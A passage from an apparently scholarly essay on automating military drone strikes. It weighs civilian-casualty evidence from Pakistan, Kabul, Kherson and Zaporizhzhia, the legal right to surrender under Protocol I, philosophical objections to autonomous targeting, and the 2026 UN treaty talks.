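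The political scientist Avery Plaw reached a much more favourable result for the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan. According to *The Moral Case for Drones* (*The New York Times*, 2012), he used four independent counts of the dead, in which civilians made up 4, 6, 17 and 20 percent. He compared these figures with those for other ways of fighting. Civilians were 46 percent of those killed when the Pakistani army fought militants on the ground in the same region, and 41 percent in Israel's targeted killings. Estimates for conventional wars of the previous two decades ran from about 33 to more than 80 percent.

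Lewis and Plaw can both be right, because Lewis measured civilian deaths per strike and Plaw measured the share of those killed who were civilians. Suppose 100 drone strikes kill 90 fighters and 10 civilians, while 100 strikes by jets kill 20 fighters and five civilians. The drones kill twice as many civilians per strike, yet civilians make up only 10 percent of the people they kill, compared with 20 percent for the jets. Lewis also compared drones with aircraft whose pilots had strict orders to protect civilians, while Plaw compared them with an army fighting its way through towns.

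Plaw's measure is also weak because it depends on who counts as a fighter. Reporters in Pakistan's tribal areas often had to rely on anonymous officials, and *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later evidence cleared them. If 20 of the 90 "fighters" in the example were civilians, the civilian share would be 30 percent instead of 10. Plaw accepted that his comparison mixed different kinds of warfare.

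Neither study is much evidence about automation, since people chose every target and steered every missile. But in Afghanistan, the crews in the least danger had the worse record on civilian harm, and together the studies count against assuming that a crew out of danger will be careful.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Drone crews who are safe themselves may still be trying to protect soldiers in danger. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American commanders expected another attack and had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

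Three days later, drone crews followed such a car around Kabul for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts thought some of the places he stopped were suspicious. They also thought the containers that men loaded into his car held explosives, but the containers almost certainly held water. When Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home, a Reaper crew fired a Hellfire missile, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

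General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". Journalists then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews with his colleagues, and on 17 September the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed only civilians. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no breach of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

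The crews and analysts had most of a day to watch the car, but the time didn't help because they had started with the wrong idea about it, and everything the driver did seemed to fit that idea. They were safe themselves but still felt pressure to act quickly because they feared for the troops at the airport.

One strike can't show how often such mistakes happen, and this one drew an outcry in large part because it happened in a capital full of journalists. But it does show a kind of error that automating the terminal phase wouldn't fix. Terminal guidance would have steered a drone to the same Corolla. Software trained to find white Corollas would have identified the car correctly without correcting the mistake about the man in it.

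### How many civilians short-range drones kill in Ukraine

The best current figures come from the United Nations' human rights monitors in Ukraine, who count only casualties they can verify. Their category of short-range drones includes FPVs and drones that drop grenades or other small munitions. The yearly totals below come from United Nations in Ukraine, the June figures from OHCHR's monthly report *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), and the October figures from a later issue by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) gives the figures for July, the worst month up to then.

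| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

Short-range drones killed 418 civilians in the first half of 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *FN melder om kraftig økning i sivile tap i Ukraina* (2026). Adding July and October brings the total to 597, already more than in all of 2025, even without August and September. The lower figure for October may partly reflect a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, in Kherson region. Long-range missiles and drones still kill more people than short-range drones do, and accounted for 177 deaths in October.

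The rise in deaths may not be due to automation. Deaths more than doubled in 2025 as terminal guidance came into large-scale use, but both armies were also flying many more drones, and flying them further. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN monitors, reports that their range grew from around 10 kilometres to as much as 30 in about a year, which brought more towns within reach. The UN's figures do not separate piloted drones from those with terminal guidance, or give the number of strikes by either army, so the risk per strike could have risen or fallen while deaths rose.

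The totals are also minimums, especially for Russian-occupied territory, where the monitors have no access. For October 2026, they verified 12 civilian deaths there from all weapons, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90.

This gap affects any comparison of the two armies. UN Geneva (2025) reported that 95 percent of the casualties from short-range drones in January 2025 occurred in territory under Ukrainian control. The Institute for the Study of War treats this as evidence of a specifically Russian practice, because both armies had roughly similar numbers of drones. For the true totals to be equal, the monitors would have to have missed 18 of every 19 casualties on the occupied side. Russia's claim for October is seven or eight times the verified number, so even undercounting on that scale would leave a large difference.

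### Pilots who meant to hit civilians

Many Russian drone pilots have apparently set out to kill civilians around Kherson, a Ukrainian-held city across the Dnipro river from Russian forces. Nearly all the arguments for keeping a pilot in control assume that he would rather not kill civilians.

*Deadly Drones* analyses 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, including 395 deaths. Of the casualties, 1,660 were in Kherson region. For the report, UN monitors visited the worst-affected places, interviewed survivors, witnesses and medical staff, and established where Russian drones had filmed more than 100 videos posted on pro-Russian social media.

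In these videos, pilots searched wide areas before closing in on cars clearly visible on the screen. Some seemed to attack the first moving vehicle they saw. Others followed buses along their normal routes and dropped explosives through the ventilation hatch in the roof. Across the front, the monitors documented at least 237 attacks that killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses, and at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency workers. Drones also killed 83 people on foot, on bicycles or on mopeds, when the pilot should have been able to see that they were civilians.

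In October 2024 a drone followed a 68-year-old man who was driving home from buying vegetables with his wife in Antonivka, just outside Kherson. He stopped and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show he was old, then raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The pilot dropped a munition on him and injured him.

The monitors concluded that drone operators had violated the rules on distinction and precautions, and that some attacks may have been war crimes. In October 2025, a separate UN commission of inquiry found that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive people from their homes and amounted to crimes against humanity, according to a summary by the Institute for the Study of War.

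According to the institute's data, the practice isn't confined to Kherson. The institute collected statements by Ukrainian officials about FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025 and found 117, including 47 in Kharkiv region and 27 in Donetsk. Only one was in Kherson, although other evidence shows frequent attacks there. The institute presents the collection as a sample, and the low count for Kherson is a good reason not to rank regions by it.

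Some of the harm may come from careless assumptions rather than malice. About two thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, while in Kherson region men make up 50 to 55 percent of the casualties from other weapons. The monitors suggest that pilots may assume that men are soldiers. The difference might also arise because men spend more time driving or working outdoors, where these drones hit most of their victims. Under either explanation, pilots hit these men despite having a live picture.

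An operator who watches until the end is therefore no safeguard if he means to kill civilians, and a weak one if he doesn't much care whom he hits. Software trained only to recognise tanks would probably have spared the man with the vegetables, as a supporter of automation could point out, but the army whose pilots attacked him would also decide what the software looks for. A Russian drone unit near Kherson has told residents that "any vehicle" in the area near the front is a legitimate target. A drone with autonomous target selection could follow that rule, because the only instructions it needs are an area and a type of target.

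Software would also apply such an order more consistently than people do. A human pilot may refuse to attack an old man with his hands up, though this one did not. So the Kherson attacks weaken the claim that human control protects civilians, without supporting the claim that automation would. They suggest that a military's orders, and whether it punishes those who break the law, affect civilians more than whether a person or software steers the drone.

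### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large Ukrainian city near the southern front. One of them, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya, exploded and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

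*The New York Times* first reported the story in August, drawing on work by Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that hit the city. Meduza summarises their reasons for thinking that nobody was flying it. The drone had a camera but no antenna through which an operator could have controlled it, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and is common in robots.

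The computer's contents were not encrypted. They included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could match against its camera's view to stay on course. They also included code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

According to the Ukrainian account, an operator set the drone to fly to this petrol station, where the software was meant to pick out a tank. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by without reaching a tank.

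The physical evidence that the drone had no pilot is strong. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, though it denied selling them in Russia. The evidence that the drone chose its own target is somewhat weaker. A drone that flies to a set point also needs no antenna, so the conclusion depends on the experts' reading of the code. The experts were Ukrainian, and the reporters photographed computers from two similar drones, not from the one that killed the three people. Jan Egeland of the Norwegian Refugee Council seems suitably cautious when he writes, in his foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), that in at least one reported case a drone "apparently" selected a target without human oversight.

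If the account is correct, people made most of the decisions that led to these deaths. They chose the city and the station, decided that propane tanks were worth hitting, and sent an explosive drone there with no way to call it back. The software had to find a tank and steer the drone to it, and it failed at the steering.

The law applies mainly to the choices people made. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, for instance by fuelling army trucks, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any military use of this one. Even if soldiers filled up there, whoever planned the attack had to consider the customers, who come and go all day. A pilot with a live picture could have waited for the forecourt to empty, but the person who programmed this drone had to decide before launch, without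 knowing who would be there when it arrived.

It is harder to say whether a pilot would have killed fewer people. He might have seen the three civilians and turned away. He might also have steered round the building and hit the propane tanks, causing an explosion that could have killed many more. Or he might have seen the civilians and attacked them, as pilots did around Kherson. The deaths show that this system was dangerous, but not that it was more dangerous than a Russian pilot flying the same drone to the same place.

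Automation kept the enemy from tracing the launch crew through a control signal, but satellite control could have done much the same. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in January 2026 Russian forces attacked vehicles 25 to 100 kilometres behind the front with Molniya-2 drones that carried Starlink terminals. If Russia still had working terminals in July, a pilot could have flown this attack from far away. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, Russia is using the city's residents to find out how often the drones fail.

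### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has published data comparing piloted and autonomous strikes on similar targets. Manufacturers quote hit rates, which measure how often a drone reaches what it aimed at, and the UN reports how many civilians died. To work out which method is safer, researchers would need a record of every launch, including how people or software controlled the drone and whom it harmed.

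The record has to include launches that ended without an attack. If pilots call off five flights in 100 because a civilian appears, researchers who look only at drones that exploded will miss those five flights, and with them one of the main benefits of having a pilot. Researchers should also classify each drone by the type of control the commander chose at launch. Otherwise a remotely controlled drone that lost its link and crashed into a house might not count against remote control.

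Commanders will probably send autonomous drones first to places with heavy jamming and few civilians, and use piloted ones in villages. A simple comparison would then make the software look safer even if it was much worse at recognising people. Researchers would therefore also need to match strikes by type of target, distance from homes, time of day and explosive charge. Molniya drones might one day allow such a comparison, because Russia has flown similar aircraft both with and without a pilot.

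Researchers who compare automated strikes with piloted ones should count pilots' deliberate attacks on civilians separately. If they included the Kherson attacks in the piloted group, almost any software would compare well. That result would be of little use to a commander who wants to spare civilians, because the commander's alternative to the software is a pilot who also wants to spare them.

Someone also has to find out who died, and check autonomous strikes as thoroughly as piloted ones. A piloted drone usually records video of its strike. If an autonomous drone kills a farmer and nobody sees it, the army's records will show no civilian deaths. Investigators from outside the army would need to visit a sample of the sites, but neither side is likely to allow that near the front.

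If piloted drones harmed civilians in 2 percent of strikes and autonomous ones in 1 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Smaller trials can easily mislead. If an army carried out 100 autonomous strikes without harming any civilians, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

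Medical researchers would deal with many of these problems by choosing the method at random. An army could do this in an evacuated trench line, where either kind of drone would be acceptable, but with no civilians present, the trial would reveal almost nothing about the risk to them. Running the trial in a village would mean experimenting on the residents. Tests on a range with dummies and parked cars could at least measure how often the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier, though not how commanders would use it.

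Testing the argument from force protection would also require the same records to include how many crew members were killed or wounded under each type of control. Without those figures, researchers can calculate Luban's ratio only for hypothetical strikes. Ukraine's drone forces already use video to confirm the hits they claim, so they could start by recording the type of control and any civilians in view. Russia could learn from published results how well the software works, so Ukraine has a real reason for secrecy. But an independent body could examine the records in confidence and publish only the civilian casualty rates.

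## People who cannot contest the machine's judgement

Complete strike records could show whether automated drones make fewer mistakes than pilots, but not whether each person a drone misjudges is wronged by being unable to contest the judgement. A soldier who has thrown down his rifle, or a farmer carrying a length of pipe, may have no way to show that the attack is a mistake in time to stop it. If this wrongs him, automating the terminal phase wrongs someone outside the crew, and the last premise of the argument from force protection is false.

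People can contest an attacker's judgement before, during or after an attack. Beforehand they usually don't know that anyone is watching, so they depend on the attacker to give them the benefit of the doubt. During the attack they can signal, for example by raising their hands, or their condition may be the signal, as with a wounded man or a child. Afterwards they or their relatives can ask for a review, which might lead to an investigation, compensation or a trial.

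### Signals, doubt and review in Protocol I

Article 41 of Protocol I protects soldiers who are recognised as hors de combat (out of the fight) or who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such (quoted in Sparrow 2015, *Twenty Seconds to Comply*). A soldier qualifies if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself. In either case, he must also stop fighting and not try to escape.

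"Should be recognized" means that attackers can't excuse themselves by not looking. "In the circumstances" gives them some leeway for what nobody could have seen. But an army that launches a drone without a video link has created those circumstances itself, and it would be odd if this released it from the duty. Article 57 suggests that it doesn't, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapons as well as calling off an attack once a mistake "becomes apparent". A commander choosing a drone therefore has to consider whether anyone could notice a mistake once the drone is in the air.

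Article 50 of Protocol I requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. On that reading, the duty to protect troops limits how much benefit of the doubt a stranger gets. Soldiers trying to surrender have no similar presumption, because Article 41 requires them to express their intention clearly.

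Victims have few legal ways to get a strike reviewed. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a state that breaks the rules liable to pay compensation, but individuals can seldom enforce this. Ukrainians can file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 to record harm caused by Russia's invasion. The Register does not yet pay anyone, and a Russian villager injured by a Ukrainian drone cannot use it.

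| Way of contesting | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal during the attack | The pilot can respond until the picture fails | The pilot can respond until the software takes over, and later only if the design and the link allow it | Works only if the software recognises the signal |
| Benefit of the doubt | The pilot judges the particular person | The pilot judges the particular person but may be unable to change his mind | People decide in advance how certain the software must be about anyone it meets |
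| Review afterwards | Usually has video to go on | Has video at least up to the moment of lock-on | May have only wreckage |

Terminal guidance mainly affects signals, and only those that people give in the last few hundred metres, which a small drone covers in about 25 seconds. Autonomous target selection affects all three. It can help with review in one respect, because the software can record exactly what it detected and with what confidence. But an FPV drone destroys itself, so the record survives only if the drone transmits it or, as in Zaporizhzhia, investigators recover a computer from the wreckage.

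### Surrendering to a drone

Soldiers do surrender to drones. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka, an island off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to an unarmed American drone that was helping warships aim their guns. In late 2022, Ukraine's army published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone.

The Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian drone crew trapped Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier, in a trench near Bakhmut in May 2023. He looked up at the drone and pleaded with gestures. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. The Russians had held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender.

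In these cases a person was watching, understood an improvised message, and had the authority to call off the attack. The crew also needed a way to accept the surrender. An FPV pilot with three minutes of battery left can't escort a prisoner, but he can turn the drone away and ask the crew of a reconnaissance drone to take over.

A human operator protects people who try to surrender only if he and his commanders respect the signal. The pilot near Kherson could see the old man's raised hands and attacked him anyway. According to a 2007 American military log published by WikiLeaks, a helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them.

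Sparrow thinks surrender will be much harder for machines to recognise than tanks. His first reason is that a machine must detect that men have dropped their weapons, left cover and put up their hands, not merely that they are there. This reason is weaker than it was in 2015, because image software has improved enormously and can now readily pick out raised hands in a clear picture. Detecting surrender is still difficult for a cheap computer on a shaking drone when the figure is muddy and seen through smoke.

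Sparrow's second reason, that the meaning of a signal depends on its context, has held up better. A man with his hands up may be surrendering, or climbing out of a trench. Soldiers may also fake surrender once they learn which signals make a drone turn away. Faking surrender to kill is perfidy, a war crime, but an army worried about this may set its software to ignore doubtful signals.

Suppose the crews of a column of tanks surrender while a weapon that can't recognise surrender is on its way. They stop, turn their guns aside and climb out. Sparrow thinks that whether the army may use such a weapon depends on how long it operates by itself between launch and impact, which he compares to the length of a leash. If it hits within a minute or so, the army may use it, because the crews have little opportunity to surrender in that time. If it searches for hours, the crews may have surrendered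 long before it finds them. Sparrow expects weapons on such a long leash to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

Terminal guidance leaves a drone to operate without human control for only about 25 seconds. A drone that searches an area on its own for half an hour does so for about 70 times as long, and a fixed-wing model can search for even longer.

Sparrow considers four remedies and doubts that any would entirely succeed. An army could require a human's permission for each attack, but then it would need the communications link that autonomy was meant to replace. It could use such weapons only in places like the open sea, but that wouldn't help in the infantry war in Ukraine. Soldiers could carry beacons that signal surrender, but every army would have to issue them, and some soldiers would switch them on to get past a drone. I find the fourth remedy, restricting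 the machine to attacking equipment, more promising. Crews who know that a drone attacks only tanks can get out and walk away, unless they are too badly wounded to move.

### Drones sent out with no link

The Ukrainian "Terminator" trial is an example of launching drones that nobody can signal to. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) first reported the story on 10 June 2026, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the army sent out ten quadcopters. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and treats it as unconfirmed.

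UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", and no video. Nobody can therefore say whether the soldiers the drones killed were fighting, lying wounded or trying to surrender.

They were very probably lawful targets, since few other people would have been at the front line there. But Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed", which is close to what Article 40 of Protocol I forbids, fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. One short test hardly amounts to that, any more than a mortar barrage does. An army that kept such drones over a trench for weeks, so that nobody there could surrender, would find it much harder to defend its conduct.

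### Asaro and Heyns on human judgement

Some philosophers and lawyers object to autonomous target selection even if the machine makes no mistakes. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped to found the campaign group ICRAC, set out an influential version in 2012. It comes down to four steps:

1. Killing someone is arbitrary unless a responsible agent has considered whether to take that life in those circumstances.
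2. Considering this means interpreting both the rules and the situation, which software cannot do.
3. A commander may delegate the decision only to another responsible agent.
4. A commander may therefore not leave it to a machine.

Asaro compares this to a trial. A defendant can question whether a rule fits his case, and only a human being can properly hear him. If software became better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, Asaro would use it to advise the people making the decision, not to replace them.

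The second step looks weaker than it did in 2012, because language models can now set out competing interpretations of a legal rule. Strike drones don't carry such models, but Asaro can't assume they never will. His argument depends more on responsibility, and he could say that a machine's interpretation doesn't count, however good it is, because no machine can be held responsible for it.

The first step is hard to reconcile with ordinary war. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individual men in it. If deciding to shell the trench counts as considering their lives, then deciding to send an autonomous drone there might count too. If deciding to shell it doesn't count, Asaro's principle rules out most artillery.

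Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called in 2013 for a pause in developing these weapons. He wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He also argued that delegating the decision removes a moment of deliberation in cases where one may be feasible. Limiting the claim to those cases makes it easier to defend than Asaro's, because nobody can deliberate about a shell in mid-air. A pilot with a working link can deliberate about the man on his screen, and an army that replaces the pilot with software gives up that deliberation.

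Terminal guidance mostly satisfies both writers, since a person has considered the particular target before the software takes over. Neither argument gives a reason to think that the person's judgement must continue until impact, although Heyns's would support a design that lets the pilot intervene if he can.

### What soldiers owe one another

A more recent argument concerns the relationship between enemy soldiers. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for an objection that would hold even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians and fewer soldiers on both sides. They start from Walzer's view that soldiers have an equal right to kill one another:

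1. Soldiers have this right because each has given up the right not to be targeted.
2. They have given it up only to agents who can weigh moral reasons and who understand the value of human life.
3. Machines can't understand this, because they have no projects of their own and no sense of their own mortality.
4. Nobody can transfer a privilege to something that cannot bear the duties that come with it.
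5. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the agreement and disrespects the soldiers it targets.

Skerker and colleagues model the agreement on volunteers and defer the question of conscripts, which is a large gap in a war with so many of them. They do not say whether the objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save. They also don't expect to persuade anyone who rejects the moral equality of combatants. On McMahan's theory, for example, an aggressor's soldier has no such agreement to appeal to.

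The second premise is the most doubtful. No soldier has ever signed this agreement, so its terms have to be those that soldiers would reasonably accept. Suppose that piloted drones would kill 30 of every 100 soldiers in a trench, and autonomous ones would kill 20 because they recognise surrender better. Most soldiers would presumably choose the autonomous drones. Skerker and colleagues could answer that hypothetical agreement is different from actual agreement, but the agreement they started with is hypothetical too.

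Sparrow had earlier argued that war requires a personal relationship between attacker and target, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target someone he may kill. In *Robots and respect*, he concedes that the strongest form of this argument requires us to think of the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool the commander uses to kill, what counts as respect depends largely on convention. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply published under the same title, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

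Skerker and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. A machine might break the relationship between commander and target if it were a full moral agent, but then the machine could itself respect the target. If it is not an agent, it is hard to see how it comes between two people any more than a missile does. This difficulty also affects their own argument, because a commander who uses a tool has not transferred his privileges to anyone.

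In another argument, proposed in 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compared autonomous weapons to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule of war but does not care about his enemies' suffering. They thought that sending him to war would be wrong and that sending a machine would be wrong for the same reason. Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so it would be an improvement on soldiers who kill out of hatred.

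Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that self-driving cars also make life-and-death decisions without moral reasons, yet few people want to ban them. He adds that these cars have to recognise hand signals from a police officer directing traffic, which he thinks is no easier than telling soldiers from civilians. But a car is designed to hit nobody, so it can stop whenever a gesture is unclear. A weapon that held its fire in the same way would spare people trying to surrender, but fighters could easily defeat it by making unclear gestures.

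### Dignity and its critics

Many campaigners say that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Paul Scharre, the defence analyst, calls this an "unusual, almost bizarre" criticism, because soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death. People who burn to death in tanks do not die with dignity, whether a person or a machine fired. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies that Scharre has missed the point, because the complaint is about respect, not about whether death by robot is more horrible. It argues that moral agents owe one another a kind of respect, in Kant's sense, that only moral agents can give.

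The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that people invoke dignity too freely. He argues that autonomous weapons pose no special threat to it, because it makes little difference to the victim whether a human or a computer directed the missile. Sharkey (2018) accepts that these weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone, because other weapons offend against it too and the word has several meanings.

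Birnbacher's reply is strong if the victim never sees the weapon coming. It is weaker for someone like Anitin, who saw the drone, pleaded with its operator and lived. It would have mattered a great deal to him if nobody had been watching. The reason doesn't depend on a theory of dignity. He had a legal right to surrender, and he needed someone, or something, that could recognise his surrender.

### Other weapons that nobody can contest

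Armies already use many weapons that cannot detect a signal of surrender. An artillery shell can spend half a minute in the air, and nobody can surrender to it. A homing missile follows a ship or an aircraft whether or not the crew has given up. Wood emphasizes such comparisons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He regards modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare, despite their limitations. A drone that sometimes fails to detect a man's raised hands still gives him a better chance to surrender than a bomb that can never detect them.

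This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a weapon is wrong merely because its targets can't contest it. It applies well to terminal guidance, because the software's 25 seconds are no longer than the flight of many shells. It applies less well to autonomous target selection, because a gunner fires at a place where someone has recently seen the enemy, while a searching drone may attack people nobody on its side has seen.

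Landmines are the closest comparison, because they also wait for someone they cannot identify. About 160 countries have joined a treaty banning mines designed to kill people, largely because these mines go on maiming civilians, though Ukraine moved to leave it in 2025 and Russia never joined. Supporters of autonomous drones should therefore be wary of citing mines as a weapon everyone accepts. But they can fairly say that a drone's battery runs out in minutes or hours, while a mine can stay dangerous for decades.

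Critics also tend to overestimate what a person can do in the last few seconds. On 12 April 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, an American crew attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in southern Serbia, steering a bomb from miles away while watching the bridge on a screen. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said that a passenger train appeared less than a second before impact. The bomb hit the train and killed at least ten people. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the UN tribunal's prosecutor considered evidence that the crew had longer than Clark said, but still thought they probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

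The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. The committee's members disagreed about whether this was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation. The first bomb shows that human control may be no help if a civilian appears too late. Before the second bomb, the crew already knew about the train and had time to hold back, so human control could have protected the passengers from it if the crew had decided not to attack.

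Operators may also defer to the machine. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the case for keeping a human in the loop is a "nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to go along with the AI. He added that it changes nothing if an operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

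That last claim goes too far. If the operator can call off the attack, he can save someone's life by disagreeing. But the pressure Hoskins describes is real, and Asaro accepts that a badly trained person who approves a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton. He says meaningful judgement also takes time, information and accountability. A crew that aims for ten hits a month instead of three may have less of all of these. Because operators may defer to the software, they should have better conditions. The risk of deference supports removing them only if they rarely overrule the software when they should.

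### How much of the objection is left

Enemy soldiers have no general right to a hearing before someone kills them. If they did, almost every ambush would be wrong. But they have a right to surrender, and civilians have a right to the benefit of the doubt. The objection is most convincing as a claim that armies should not needlessly make these rights useless.

Part of that claim concerns lives that researchers could count. Suppose that in ten of every 1,000 attacks, someone surrenders or a civilian appears during the last 25 seconds. A pilot with a fibre-optic link notices six of them in time. A pilot flying by radio loses the picture in half of these attacks and notices three. With terminal guidance and no way to abort, the crew spares nobody. On these numbers, automation removes three chances to spare someone per 1,000 attacks compared with radio, and six compared with fibre. A commander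 could reasonably accept such a loss if terminal guidance prevented more harm elsewhere, for instance by stopping drones from crashing into houses when they lose their signal.

An abort button that works while the link lasts would save some of those lives without putting the crew in much more danger. If the army can easily provide one and doesn't, the people it kills have a complaint that doesn't depend on dignity or on what machines can understand. The complaint is weaker if the pilot would have lost the link anyway.

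Autonomous target selection is harder to justify, because it can deny people any chance to surrender throughout a long search. It also applies one standard of certainty to everyone, although the same software is wrong about more of its targets in a village than in a trench line, as in Burgoon's example. Article 50 sets no required percentage of certainty, but it requires real doubt about a particular person to count in that person's favour.

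Sparrow notes that surrender also spares the victors' lives, since they would otherwise have to go on fighting. Soldiers who know a drone will kill them even if they surrender have less reason to stop shooting. A drone meant to protect the attacking side's soldiers could therefore get its infantry killed when they have to take a trench.

### Ukraine's rules and the Geneva talks

UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the rules of Ukraine's defence ministry prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. It also said that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons that use AI. Both statements could be true if the ministry's rule is an internal instruction not backed by law or published policy. If a person must confirm the target just before impact, a drone that has lost its link could not comply. Terminal guidance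 would comply more easily if the rule only requires the pilot to choose the target at lock-on.

Most governments want a treaty on these weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on them in a committee of the UN General Assembly, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. According to a UN transcript, a group of government experts had already settled on a set of elements for a possible agreement.

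In November the member states could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts instead have until the end of 2028 to draft an agreement, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

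The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Terminal guidance seems to fall outside this definition as long as a person picks the target. Even a binding treaty that used it might therefore let armies decide whether a pilot can still call off a guided drone in its last 25 seconds.

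## Whether safer strikes mean more strikes

If automated strikes became safer for everyone near them, including civilians, governments might use force more often. The extra fighting could kill more people than the safer strikes saved.

### How protecting soldiers could lead to more wars

Leaders who send soldiers to war risk losing public support when the soldiers die. American support for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq fell as casualties rose. A leader who expects this has a reason to avoid a war, or to end one sooner. If machines replace the soldiers, that reason weakens, although people in the country under attack may be in as much danger as before.

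*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) compares the loss of two American aircraft over Bosnia in 1995. Enemy fighters shot down Captain Scott O'Grady's plane, and he hid from them for six days. His rescue became a major news story. That August, enemy fire brought down a Predator surveillance drone, which attracted much less attention.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues apply the argument to autonomous weapons. They assume that these weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do, which they consider optimistic. Even then, they argue, more wars can outweigh fewer deaths in each war.

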